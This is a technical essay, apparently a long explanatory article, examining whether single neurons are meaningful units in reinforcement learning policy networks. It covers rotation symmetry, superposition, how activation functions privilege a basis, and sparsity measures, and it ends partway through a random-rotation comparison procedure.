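# Whether Individual Neurons Are the Natural Units of Reinforcement Learning Policy Networks

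## Neurons, directions and the parts of a policy network

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns a score called a reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that scored well more likely. In most modern agents, a neural network called the policy network picks the action. It turns an observation (camera pixels, a board position, a list of joint angles) into an action or a probability for each action. To do this, it computes intermediate quantities and holds them in the activations of its neurons. Explaining what the agent does requires knowing how its neurons represent those quantities. Each quantity might have its own neuron, or it might be a pattern spread over many neurons, in which case studying one neuron at a time can be badly misleading.

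Suppose a driving agent must keep track of its distance $a$ from the car ahead and its own speed $b$, and has two neurons for the job. It could store $a$ in the first neuron and $b$ in the second. It could also store

$$h_1=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},$$

which is the same code turned by 45 degrees. Say the next layer needs some weighted sum $w_1a+w_2b$. From the plain code it gets this with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. From the rotated code it gets exactly the same number with weights $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$. The two sets of weights even have the same sum of squares, so a training penalty on large weights doesn't favor either code. As far as a linear readout is concerned, there is nothing to choose between them.

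Changing a single neuron has different effects in the two codes. Suppose the distance is $a=3$ and the speed is $b=1$. If an experimenter sets the first neuron of the plain code to zero, the agent loses its distance but keeps its speed. In the rotated code, the neurons hold about 1.41 and 2.83, and neither represents distance alone. Setting the first neuron to zero there makes both readouts return 2, so the distance reads too short and the speed too high.

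A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, measured after the activation function unless otherwise noted. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the special case with one nonzero weight. A basis is a set of axes for describing a layer's activity, and in the neuron basis each axis is one neuron. A rotation replaces one set of perpendicular axes with another without changing lengths or angles. A quantity is aligned if it lies along one neuron or a few, and rotated if it lies along a direction that mixes many.

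### What a policy network contains

The simplest policy network is a stack of layers. Each multiplies the previous layer's activity by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies an activation function to every neuron separately:

$$h^{(l)}=\sigma\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\right).$$

The usual choices for $\sigma$ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The policy head follows the last hidden layer. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the policy head gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For continuous actions such as motor torques, it typically produces the mean of a bell curve, from which the agent draws its action. Many agents also have a value head, which predicts future reward. Training uses this prediction, but the agent can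 act without it.

An image classifier learns from a correct answer for every picture. A policy gets only the rewards that followed its actions, and the algorithm has to estimate from them how much better each action was than expected, a number called the advantage, $A_i$ for the $i$-th recorded action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced the widely used algorithm PPO, start from the standard estimate of how to change the weights $\theta$:

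$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i;\theta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded actions, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i;\theta)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. A step along $g$ raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. PPO adds a limit on how much an update can gain by changing any of these probabilities.

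The objective depends on the hidden layers only through the action probabilities. Two networks that produce the same probabilities earn the same reward even if they store their quantities in differently rotated codes, so reward alone can't favor one neuron per quantity. If training does produce such a code, the cause must be something else, such as the activation function or the optimizer. However, when the policy and value heads share hidden layers, PPO adds the value head's prediction error to the objective, and some neurons may then carry quantities that only the value head uses.

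### Four designs that recur

For seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues used a policy with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons and a separate value network. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, also favored tanh, two hidden layers and separate networks. On one simulated running task, its best policies had only 16 to 32 neurons per layer. The agent code in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) still includes two 64-unit tanh layers for the policy and two more for the value. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives the policy 512-unit ReLU layers and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread. Results from a 64-unit tanh network may not carry over to networks like this.

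Policies for Atari games take pixels as input and are commonly convolutional ReLU networks. The network in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and then the heads. A channel is the convolutional counterpart of a neuron. It is a feature map computed with the same weights at every position in the image, so the question of whether a channel is a natural unit applies to the whole map.

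The recurrent convolutional design matters here because it is used by an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later analyzed its internal workings in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). A convolutional encoder feeds three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. The network runs through those layers three times for every move, keeps their state from one move to the next, and ends in a policy head and a value head. It trained on 10-by-10 boards, so each layer's hidden state holds 3,200 numbers, in 32 channels of 100.

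Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a transformer. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as one position in a sequence, as a language model treats a word (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). The version studied in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has 15 layers and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for every square. Each layer adds its output to that vector, called the residual stream. Leela's training also differs from PPO. It plays against itself, with a tree search guided by the network choosing every move, and the policy head learns to match the search.

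In *RLBenchNet*, Smirnov and Gu (2025) trained seven architectures with PPO and found that the best one depended on the task. Plain layered networks did best on a simulated walking task, while on a hard memory task only two kinds of transformer and the Mamba-2 sequence model learned anything useful. A finding about neurons in one architecture shouldn't be assumed to hold in others until someone repeats it there.

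### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds a causal condition. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must affect the behavior tied to both. In the driving example, both neurons of the rotated code meet this definition, and neither neuron of the plain code does.

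A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each quantity its own. The rotated code is an example. It stores two quantities in two neurons along perpendicular directions, and turning the axes back by 45 degrees gives each quantity its own axis again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same rotation to make this point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They argue that how a neuron responds depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the angles between the stored directions don't.

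In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, in directions that overlap. A feature here is any quantity or property that the network represents. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colors and two neurons. Red gets the direction $(1,0)$, green $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, each at 120 degrees to the other two. No rotation can give each color its own neuron, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes.

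The arrangement can still work when only one color is present. If red is present with strength $t$, a readout along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers red exactly. If all three colors are present equally, the arrows cancel and the layer's activity is zero, the same as when no color is present. So superposition suits features that rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data, without reinforcement learning. With five features and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

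In reinforcement learning, the agent's behavior determines which features occur together in its data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a two-step task with three features, two dimensions and a choice between two branches. On one branch, features 1 and 2 never appear together. An agent that always takes this branch can let them share a direction without causing errors, and every optimal code for its data does so. The other branch sometimes requires both features at once, so the shared direction causes errors there and makes the branch look worse than it is. In the paper's numerical example, this second branch returns −0.5 under the current code but would return 0.5 if the network refitted its code to that branch. The branch the agent prefers returns 0. The theorem covers a small linear model, but the paper also reports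 that neural networks trained with PPO develop different patterns of interference depending on which action they favored at the start. This suggests that two agents with the same architecture and task could end up with different features sharing directions.

An analyst can't distinguish rotation from superposition in a trained network by the neurons' responses alone. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list both as explanations of polysemantic neurons, along with redundancy that noise during training can produce. Choosing better axes is enough to handle a rotated code, but superposition requires more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder provides these directions. It is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

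### Three meanings of "privileged"

Researchers often frame the question as whether the neuron basis is privileged. This can mean three different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The architectural claim is that the network's design treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. An activation function applied to each neuron separately has this effect. If the rotated driving code passes through a ReLU with $a=1$ and $b=3$, the first neuron's negative value becomes zero, and the two quantities can no longer be told apart. The plain code passes through unchanged. The claim applies to particular layers, so it can be true of only part of a policy. The Sokoban agent's encoder has two convolutional layers with no activation function, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that its weights have no privileged basis. One example is not enough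 to explain the symmetry argument behind this.

The alignment claim is that, after training, the activations line up with the neurons. This can be false even when the architectural claim is true. If $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1 and each rotated neuron has a bias of 1 added, neither neuron's input goes negative, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged and the next layer can subtract the bias. The rotated code therefore survives even though the layer's design singles out the axes. A tanh layer permits nearly the same thing when activations are small, because tanh is almost linear near zero. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat a privileged basis as something that encourages alignment and as the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but not as a guarantee that it will be.

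Some alignment with individual coordinates can also appear where the design gives no reason for it. Every operation that reads from or writes to a language model's residual stream does so through a full matrix, so the individual coordinates should be arbitrary. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They suspect the cause is the optimizer, Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, but they don't call this settled. They studied a text model, so Leela's residual stream may not behave the same way.

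The causal claim is that the computation which produces the agent's actions runs through single neurons. Clean alignment doesn't establish this. A neuron could track the distance to the car ahead perfectly but feed only the value head, so changing it would not affect the action. A neuron's influence could also depend on the situation. In the Sokoban agent, some channels mark the squares through which a box will move and others mark the agent's own path. Taufeeque and colleagues forced a different move 86.3 percent of the time when they edited the box channels, but only 53.2 percent of the time when they edited the agent channels. They attribute the lower rate to the agent channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

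So each claim can hold without the next. Testing the causal claim requires changing the neuron, running the network again and comparing the actions. Causal mediation analysis formalizes this test, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats the single neuron as only one of the components an analyst could apply it to. Even a clear effect doesn't show that a neuron encodes a variable by itself. In the rotated driving code, zeroing one neuron changes what the agent does, although the network encodes neither distance nor speed in that neuron alone.

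## Which layers have a privileged basis: the symmetry argument

Pencil and paper are enough to settle the architectural claim, because it depends on how the network is built and not on what training did to it. Take a hidden layer with weight matrix $W_1$ before it, $W_2$ after it and an activation function $s$ in between:

$$f(x)=W_2\,s(W_1x).$$

Now turn the layer's axes with an invertible matrix $R$. Replace $W_1$ by $RW_1$, and let the next layer turn everything back by replacing $W_2$ with $W_2R^{-1}$. (Biases change along with $W_1$, so the formulas leave them out.) Writing $z=W_1x$, the new network computes $W_2R^{-1}s(Rz)$. This matches the old network for every $z$, whatever $W_2$ is, only if

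$$s(Rz)=R\,s(z).$$

A function with this property is called equivariant to $R$. If the equation holds for every rotation, we can't tell from the agent's behavior which way the axes point, and the neurons are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If it holds only when $R$ relabels or rescales neurons, the network's design makes the neurons a privileged basis.

ReLU fails the test for the 45-degree turn from the driving example. With $z=(1,-1)$, ReLU gives $(1,0)$. Turning $z$ first gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative, and turning that back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Changing the next layer's matrix can't correct this. The original layer maps both $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-2)$ to $(1,0)$, but after the turn the same two inputs come out as about $(1.41,0)$ and $(2.12,0)$, and no matrix sends both of those to $(1,0)$.

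The changes of axes that do pass depend on the activation function:

| Activation function | Changes of axes that leave the network's function intact |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Tanh | Reordering neurons and flipping their signs |
| GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers | Reordering neurons |
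| Rotation-symmetric | Any rotation or reflection |

ReLU allows rescaling because doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. Tanh doesn't allow rescaling (tanh 1 is 0.76 and tanh 2 is 0.96), but it allows sign flips because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh z$. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d$ free scaling factors and $d!$ orderings for a ReLU layer with $d$ neurons. Rotations of a 64-neuron layer have 2,016 free angles, but ReLU allows only the rotations that reorder neurons.

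The last row of the table is unusual, since almost no working policy uses such a function. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, builds one by applying tanh to the length of the whole activity vector and keeping its direction:

$$s(z)=\tanh(\lVert z\rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

It sends $(1,-1)$ to about $(0.63,-0.63)$, with or without a turn and a turn back. Ordinary tanh gives $(0.76,-0.76)$ without the turn and $(0.63,-0.63)$ with it. In a later paper, Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this freedom to rewire a layer so that each neuron connects to just one neuron in the next, without changing the network's function at all. In such a network, "what does neuron 7 do?" has no answer until someone chooses the axes. (Training experiments with these functions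 come later.)

The table's pattern is general. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) use a slightly looser test, in which the next layer may undo a change $A$ with any invertible matrix $B$. They prove that if a function acts on each neuron separately, isn't constant or linear, and is differentiable except at finitely many points, then $A$ can only reorder and rescale neurons. The idea of the proof is to suppose that a new neuron receives a mixture $a_1z_1+a_2z_2$. The test then requires $s(a_1z_1+a_2z_2)$ to equal $b_1s(z_1)+b_2s(z_2)$ for some constants $b_1$ and $b_2$. The right side's slope in $z_1$ doesn't depend on $z_2$, but the left side's does unless $s$ is a straight line or either $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero.

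Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on small convolutional image classifiers. They transformed the channels just before an activation function, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, as expected from the algebra.

For tanh, a stronger result covers any two networks with the same function, not just those related by a linear change of axes. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that if two such networks have one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, they have the same number of neurons, and the neurons agree up to order and sign. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to any depth, for almost every setting of the weights. Its conditions include a path from each neuron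 to the output, and no two neurons in a layer whose incoming weights and biases agree up to sign. Earlier work needed conditions that *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes as unrealistic for modern networks, such as full connectivity and nonzero biases everywhere.

This is consistent with the earlier point that reward can't distinguish between rotated codes, because "the same function" here means the same output on every possible input, while reward depends only on the states an agent actually meets. Two policies can therefore earn identical rewards and still differ on inputs that neither meets. For instance, the rotated driving code with a bias of 1 works only as long as the agent meets no distance and speed that push a neuron below zero.

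### The test applied to a policy network

In a plain feedforward policy, every hidden layer ends in ReLU or tanh, which makes its individual neurons a privileged basis. This holds both before and after the activation function, because each input coordinate affects only the matching output coordinate. The weight matrices don't favor any basis. For instance, the policy and value heads apply full matrices to the last hidden layer, and these could compensate for a rotation of that layer if the activation function allowed one.

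In a convolutional layer, a change of axes has to treat all positions alike, so it can mix only channels. If a ReLU follows the convolution, the change can only reorder and rescale whole channels. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) treats each channel at each position as a separate axis before pooling, and notes that pooling merges several of these into a coarser one.

By contrast, the Sokoban agent's encoder has no activation function, so it falls under the table's first row. If we mix the channels between its two convolutional layers with any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the second layer, the agent makes exactly the same moves. A box-detecting channel found there would therefore belong to only one of infinitely many equivalent descriptions. All of these descriptions share the product of the two layers, a single linear filter from the board to whatever comes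 next, so this filter is the thing to interpret. Even the encoder's output channels are arbitrary, as long as each later layer reads them through its own weights.

The same agent's recurrent layers are a convolutional version of the LSTM, a design in which gates control what the network remembers. In a standard LSTM, the memory $c$ and the output $h$ follow

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t),$$

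where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, $g_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ control forgetting, writing and output. These products tie each gate to one memory entry. Suppose the memory is $(2,4)$ and the forget gate is $(1,0)$, which keeps the first entry and erases the second, leaving $(2,0)$. Turn the memory by 45 degrees, apply the same gate and turn back, and the result is $(-1,1)$. Only two kinds of change survive the test: reordering memory entries together with their gates, and flipping the sign of an entry along with its new content and its output. The network also reuses its weights at every time step, so the same relabeling has to apply throughout an episode. The agent's recurrent channels therefore have the privileged basis that its encoder lacks.

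Normalization layers differ in whether they favor the neuron axes. Layer normalization subtracts the average over a layer's neurons, which singles out the direction in which all neurons increase equally, but any rotation that preserves this direction passes the test. It usually also multiplies each neuron by a learned gain, which a following weight matrix can absorb. Batch normalization favors the neuron axes because it divides each neuron by its own spread across many inputs. In a ReLU policy with layer normalization, such as the 512-unit design described earlier, the symmetry of layer normalization hardly matters because the ReLU has already singled out the neurons.

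In a transformer, the answer differs by component. Yamins and Nayebi show that in an idealized transformer you can multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix, adjust every layer that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs. (With layer normalization, fewer matrices work.) The coordinates inside an attention head are arbitrary too. A head compares positions through products of vectors called queries and keys, and a matching change to the keys cancels any invertible change to the queries. The head's attention pattern and output stay the same, so the head as a whole is a reasonable unit even though its coordinates aren't. The neurons in the feedforward layers are privileged because they have an ordinary activation function. For Leela, this means that the architecture gives a reason to treat the feedforward neurons as units, but not the 768 numbers per square.

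Training can favor some residual-stream coordinates anyway, as the extreme values described earlier suggest. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one language model with the most correlated coordinate of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, which the symmetry argument can't explain. The best rotation they could find did better still, so the original axes aren't ideal units. None of these models is a reinforcement learning agent.

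The environment fixes the axes of the output layer. A policy head gives each action a score, called a logit. Swapping the logits for "left" and "right" would make the agent turn the wrong way, because no later weight matrix can swap them back. The only change that never affects the action probabilities is adding the same number to every logit. The axes are also fixed when a Gaussian policy outputs a mean for each motor, because each mean drives a particular motor. This is true even if the policy's random exploration is equally large for every motor, so that the noise itself has no preferred axes.

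Knowing exactly what each output means doesn't guarantee that an analyst can find a hidden neuron for it. A logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, so "left" corresponds to a direction in that layer, usually one that combines several neurons.

### The scale of a tanh layer

A ReLU layer singles out its neurons equally strongly at any input scale, because shrinking every input tenfold also shrinks the outputs tenfold and leaves the kink at zero. The effect depends on whether the inputs cross zero in the states the agent encounters.

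Tanh is different, because for small inputs it is nearly the identity. To a good approximation,

$$\tanh z\approx z-\frac{z^3}{3},$$

so tanh 0.1 is about 0.0997. Take the input $(0.1,0)$, turn it by 45 degrees, apply tanh and turn it back. The first coordinate comes out as 0.0998, when tanh without the turn gives 0.0997, a difference of under 0.2 percent. With $(2,0)$ the two results are 1.26 and 0.96, a difference of 30 percent. A tanh policy with small activations can therefore hold a rotated code almost for free, while one with large activations can't. The pressure toward the neuron axes should grow roughly with the square of the activations' size while they are small.

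This is an inference from the mathematics, not a finding about trained agents. It suggests measuring how much each neuron's input varies from state to state in the common 64-unit tanh policies before assuming anything about their neurons. Variation matters more than size, because a neuron whose input stays between 0.9 and 1.1 is also nearly linear over that range, with a gentler slope than near zero. Observation scaling, initial weights and length of training would all affect this variation, so the tanh could favor the neuron basis to considerably different degrees in two policies with the same architecture.

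### What a privileged basis leaves open

The symmetry argument is stronger evidence against neurons being the natural units than for it. If the activation function, the starting weights and the optimizer all treat rotations alike, training is equally likely to end in any rotated version of a code, so the code could align with the neurons only by chance. Bird points out that this is vanishingly unlikely in a layer with many neurons. If the activation function breaks the symmetry, some codes may be easier to use than others, but the easier ones need not have one neuron per quantity, and training need not find them. Godfrey and colleagues caution that their theory leaves out regularization, including any bias from the training algorithm itself.

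The quantities that individual neurons compute may not be the variables a person would list for the task. Suppose the driving agent should brake with force $\max(0,b-a)$, where $a$ is its distance and $b$ is its speed, in suitable units. A single ReLU neuron with weights $-1$ on $a$ and $1$ on $b$ computes this exactly. This neuron is the natural unit of the computation, but an analyst who probes the layer for distance and speed would call the code rotated, because the neuron mixes them. An activation function favors axes along which it can do something useful, such as switching off below a threshold, and here that axis is $b-a$.

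### When minimal networks must share their axes

Yamins and Nayebi reach a stronger result by adding assumptions about the task. They call two networks, A and B, weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant carries A's activity, measured before the activation function, onto B's without losing information. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, up to order and (for ReLU) scale. Weak alignment is a looser condition because it permits any rotation. In their first theorem, they prove that if A and B are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers, every neuron in A's earlier layer that the task uses matches a distinct neuron in B.

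A ReLU neuron counts as used if the task's inputs push it both above and below zero, the next layer gives it some weight, and no other neuron switches at the same boundary. Such a neuron puts a crease in the next layer's response, along the flat surface where the neuron's input is zero. The linear map between the networks can't remove or add a crease, so some neuron in B must cause a crease in the same place. Two linear functions that are zero on the same flat surface are multiples of each other, so the two neurons compute the same thing, apart from scale.

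To turn this into a number, let $m$ be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can solve the task to a given accuracy, and let $d$ be the layer's width. Then at least a fraction

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

of A's neurons have a match in B. A hard task, in this theory, is one that forces $m$ close to $d$. A second theorem removes the need to assume weak alignment at the hidden layers. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant neurons, agreement at the output forces agreement at the layer before it, then the one before that, and so on back through the network. Exceptions exist, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Versions of both theorems also allow for approximate agreement.

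An over-sized policy network probably gets little from the first guarantee. The large comparison of design choices described earlier found that policies with 16 to 32 neurons per layer did best on one running task. If 32 neurons suffice, then $m$ is at most 32, and the guarantee covers at most half of a 64-neuron layer and a sixteenth of a 512-neuron one. (That comparison favored tanh, while the theorems cover ReLU and a smooth relative called softplus, so the numbers are only illustrative. Yamins and Nayebi expect a tanh version to work, with saturated neurons as the main difficulty.)

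Yamins and Nayebi answer this kind of worry by pointing out that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in each layer. They guess that $m/d$ is often moderate or high in practice. Their examples are image classifiers and language models, where larger networks keep improving because the task is so broad. That reasoning seems much weaker for a simulated robot with a few joints. They also say that estimating the ratio would require experiments, such as retraining with narrower layers, which takes little compute for small policies.

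Surplus neurons don't necessarily lead to a rotated code. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad catalog of weight changes that preserve the function of a one-hidden-layer network on all inputs. It proves that every such change amounts to adding, duplicating and rescaling features, or undoing one of these. Throughout these changes, at least one neuron still represents each essential feature, up to scaling and duplication. The extra width can add groups of neurons whose outputs cancel, or copies of existing neurons. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 could become three identical neurons with outgoing weights of 1, and deleting any one of them would then remove only a third of the original effect. The result requires the function to stay the same on all inputs, so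 it doesn't exclude rotated codes that work only in the states the agent visits.

Separately trained image classifiers fall between the extremes. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, allowing only a reordering and rescaling of channels at the join. For most layers, this reduced accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points. When the join could mix channels freely, almost no accuracy was lost. Reordering and rescaling therefore accounted for much of the difference between the networks but not all of it, so training doesn't produce exactly matching neurons even on a task with fixed answers.

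The theorems assume that the two networks' outputs already agree, up to a linear map, on a shared set of inputs, which may not hold in reinforcement learning. Training on the same labels pushes two classifiers' outputs toward agreement, but training on the same reward often doesn't do this for two policies. Two driving agents can earn the same return when one overtakes early and the other waits, and they will then train on different states as well. Even on XOR, which has only four inputs, Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks and got six distinct solutions in two families that compute different functions. Before applying the theorems to a pair of policies, one therefore has to check that their outputs agree on common states.

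## How alignment with neurons is measured

The symmetry argument shows which layers could favor their neurons, but recordings are needed to determine whether a trained layer's activity aligns with its neurons. An analyst runs the agent through many states and records every neuron's activation in each one, producing a table with one row per state and one column per neuron.

Some popular summaries of such a table can't measure alignment with neurons, because they stay the same however we rotate the layer's axes. Others depend on the axes, but also on things unrelated to alignment, such as the shape of the activation function.

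### What rotation changes and what it leaves alone

The simplest measure that depends on the axes is a count of active neurons. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls a neuron active if its average activation after the ReLU exceeds 0.01. The result depends on the threshold, so many researchers prefer a graded measure of sparsity, meaning how far a few entries of a vector dominate the rest. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defines one for a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers:

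$$\text{Hoyer}(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i|x_i|\,\big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

It equals 1 when only one number is nonzero, and 0 when all the numbers have the same size, whatever their signs. The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income inequality, first sorts the sizes from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)}\le\dots\le c_{(n)}$:

$$\text{Gini}(x)=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}.$$

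The Gini coefficient of the absolute values of $n$ numbers is 0 when they are all equal and $1-1/n$ when only one is nonzero. Kurtosis measures one coordinate at a time. For a neuron with activation $h$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across states, it is the average of $(h-\mu)^4$ divided by $\sigma^4$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a neuron that switches on in one state out of a hundred, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of about 98.

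The measures that rotation leaves alone start from the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

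It equals $k$ when the activity varies equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. A cruder alternative is the number of components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, the agent meets four states equally often, and each state switches on a different neuron with activation 1. Now rotate the layer by a normalized Hadamard matrix, whose rows are perpendicular and whose entries all have the same size:

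$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $Q$ now give the activity in the four states. In each row the absolute values sum to 2 and the squares sum to 1, so Hoyer sparsity falls from 1 to $(2-2)/(2-1)=0$. Once we subtract the mean, the four states form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which has a variance of $\tfrac14$ in each of three perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is therefore $(\tfrac34)^2/\tfrac{3}{16}=3$. Rotation doesn't change the tetrahedron's shape, so the ratio stays at 3.

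| Measure | One neuron per state | After the Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with average activation above 0.01 | 4 | 1 |
| Hoyer sparsity of each state | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index of each state | 0.75 | 0 |
| Kurtosis of each neuron | 2.33 | 1 (undefined for one constant neuron) |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Principal components for 90% of variance | 3 | 3 |

The active count drops to one after rotation, even though the rotated code spreads every state over all four neurons. The one neuron counted as active has activation ½ in every state, so it carries no information. The other three switch between ½ and −½ and average zero, so they aren't counted. Norton's rule is safe for ReLU neurons because they can average zero only by never firing. For a tanh policy, the rule should average the absolute activation instead, which gives a count of 4 for both codes.

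A ReLU layer can't output the rotated code because it contains negative numbers, but it can output the code with a constant added, as with the rotated driving code. Adding ½ to every neuron gives the four states the activations $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,0,1,0)$, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$. Hoyer sparsity is 0 for the first and 0.59 for each of the others, though the code is just as rotated as before. A moderate sparsity score in a ReLU layer is therefore weak evidence that each state, or each quantity, has its own neuron.

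### Sparse over neurons or sparse over states

The Hoyer and Gini formulas measure sparsity over neurons for one state when applied to a row of the table, and sparsity over states for one neuron when applied to a column. Hoyer notes that transposing the data swaps these two measures, and illustrates the difference with diseases that are rare but cause many symptoms.

Row sparsity and column sparsity are both 1 in the four-state example, but one can be 1 while the other is 0. If one neuron fires equally in every state and the other three never fire, every row has sparsity 1, but the column of the firing neuron has sparsity 0 because its activity carries no information about the state. If instead all four neurons fire equally in only one state, every column has sparsity 1, but the only row with any activity has sparsity 0. Each neuron then looks like a selective detector, but all four detect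 the same state. A claim that a policy is "sparse" can't be checked without knowing which kind of sparsity it refers to.

Layers of different widths are also difficult to compare. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, including that multiplying every number by a constant should change nothing, and that adding zeros should raise sparsity. Only the Gini index met all six. Another requirement, that duplicating every entry should leave sparsity unchanged, matters most here because wide networks can contain copies of the same neuron. Duplicating both entries of $(1,0)$ lowers Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0.59 but leaves the Gini index at 0.5. The requirement about zeros has a drawback for policies, because a layer scores as sparser when it accumulates dead neurons.

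The participation ratio is invariant to rotation, but it can change under rescaling that preserves the network's function. In a ReLU layer, multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, yet for the four-state code this lowers the participation ratio from 3 to about 1.05. Standardizing every neuron first removes this problem, but the result then depends on the axes, because each neuron is standardized separately.

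With those cautions, the invariant measures estimate how many dimensions the layer uses. Norton trained three Pong agents that each kept 64 neurons active at the output of one layer, but their participation ratios ranged from about 11 to 29. The estimates also need plenty of data, since with 30 evaluation episodes they could be off by as much as 5. Even a perfect estimate of 11 would not show whether those dimensions lie along 11 neurons or along 11 mixtures of all 64.

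### Comparing the neurons with random rotations

A Hoyer sparsity of 0.4 means little by itself. The natural comparison is with the same activity described in other coordinates:

1. Record the layer's activations in a fixed set of states, and compute the measure in the neuron basis.
2. Draw a rotation matrix at random, with every rotation equally likely.
3. Multiply every recorded row by the matrix, and compute the measure again.
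4. Repeat the draw many times, which gives a distribution of scores.
5. Find where the neuron basis falls in that distribution.

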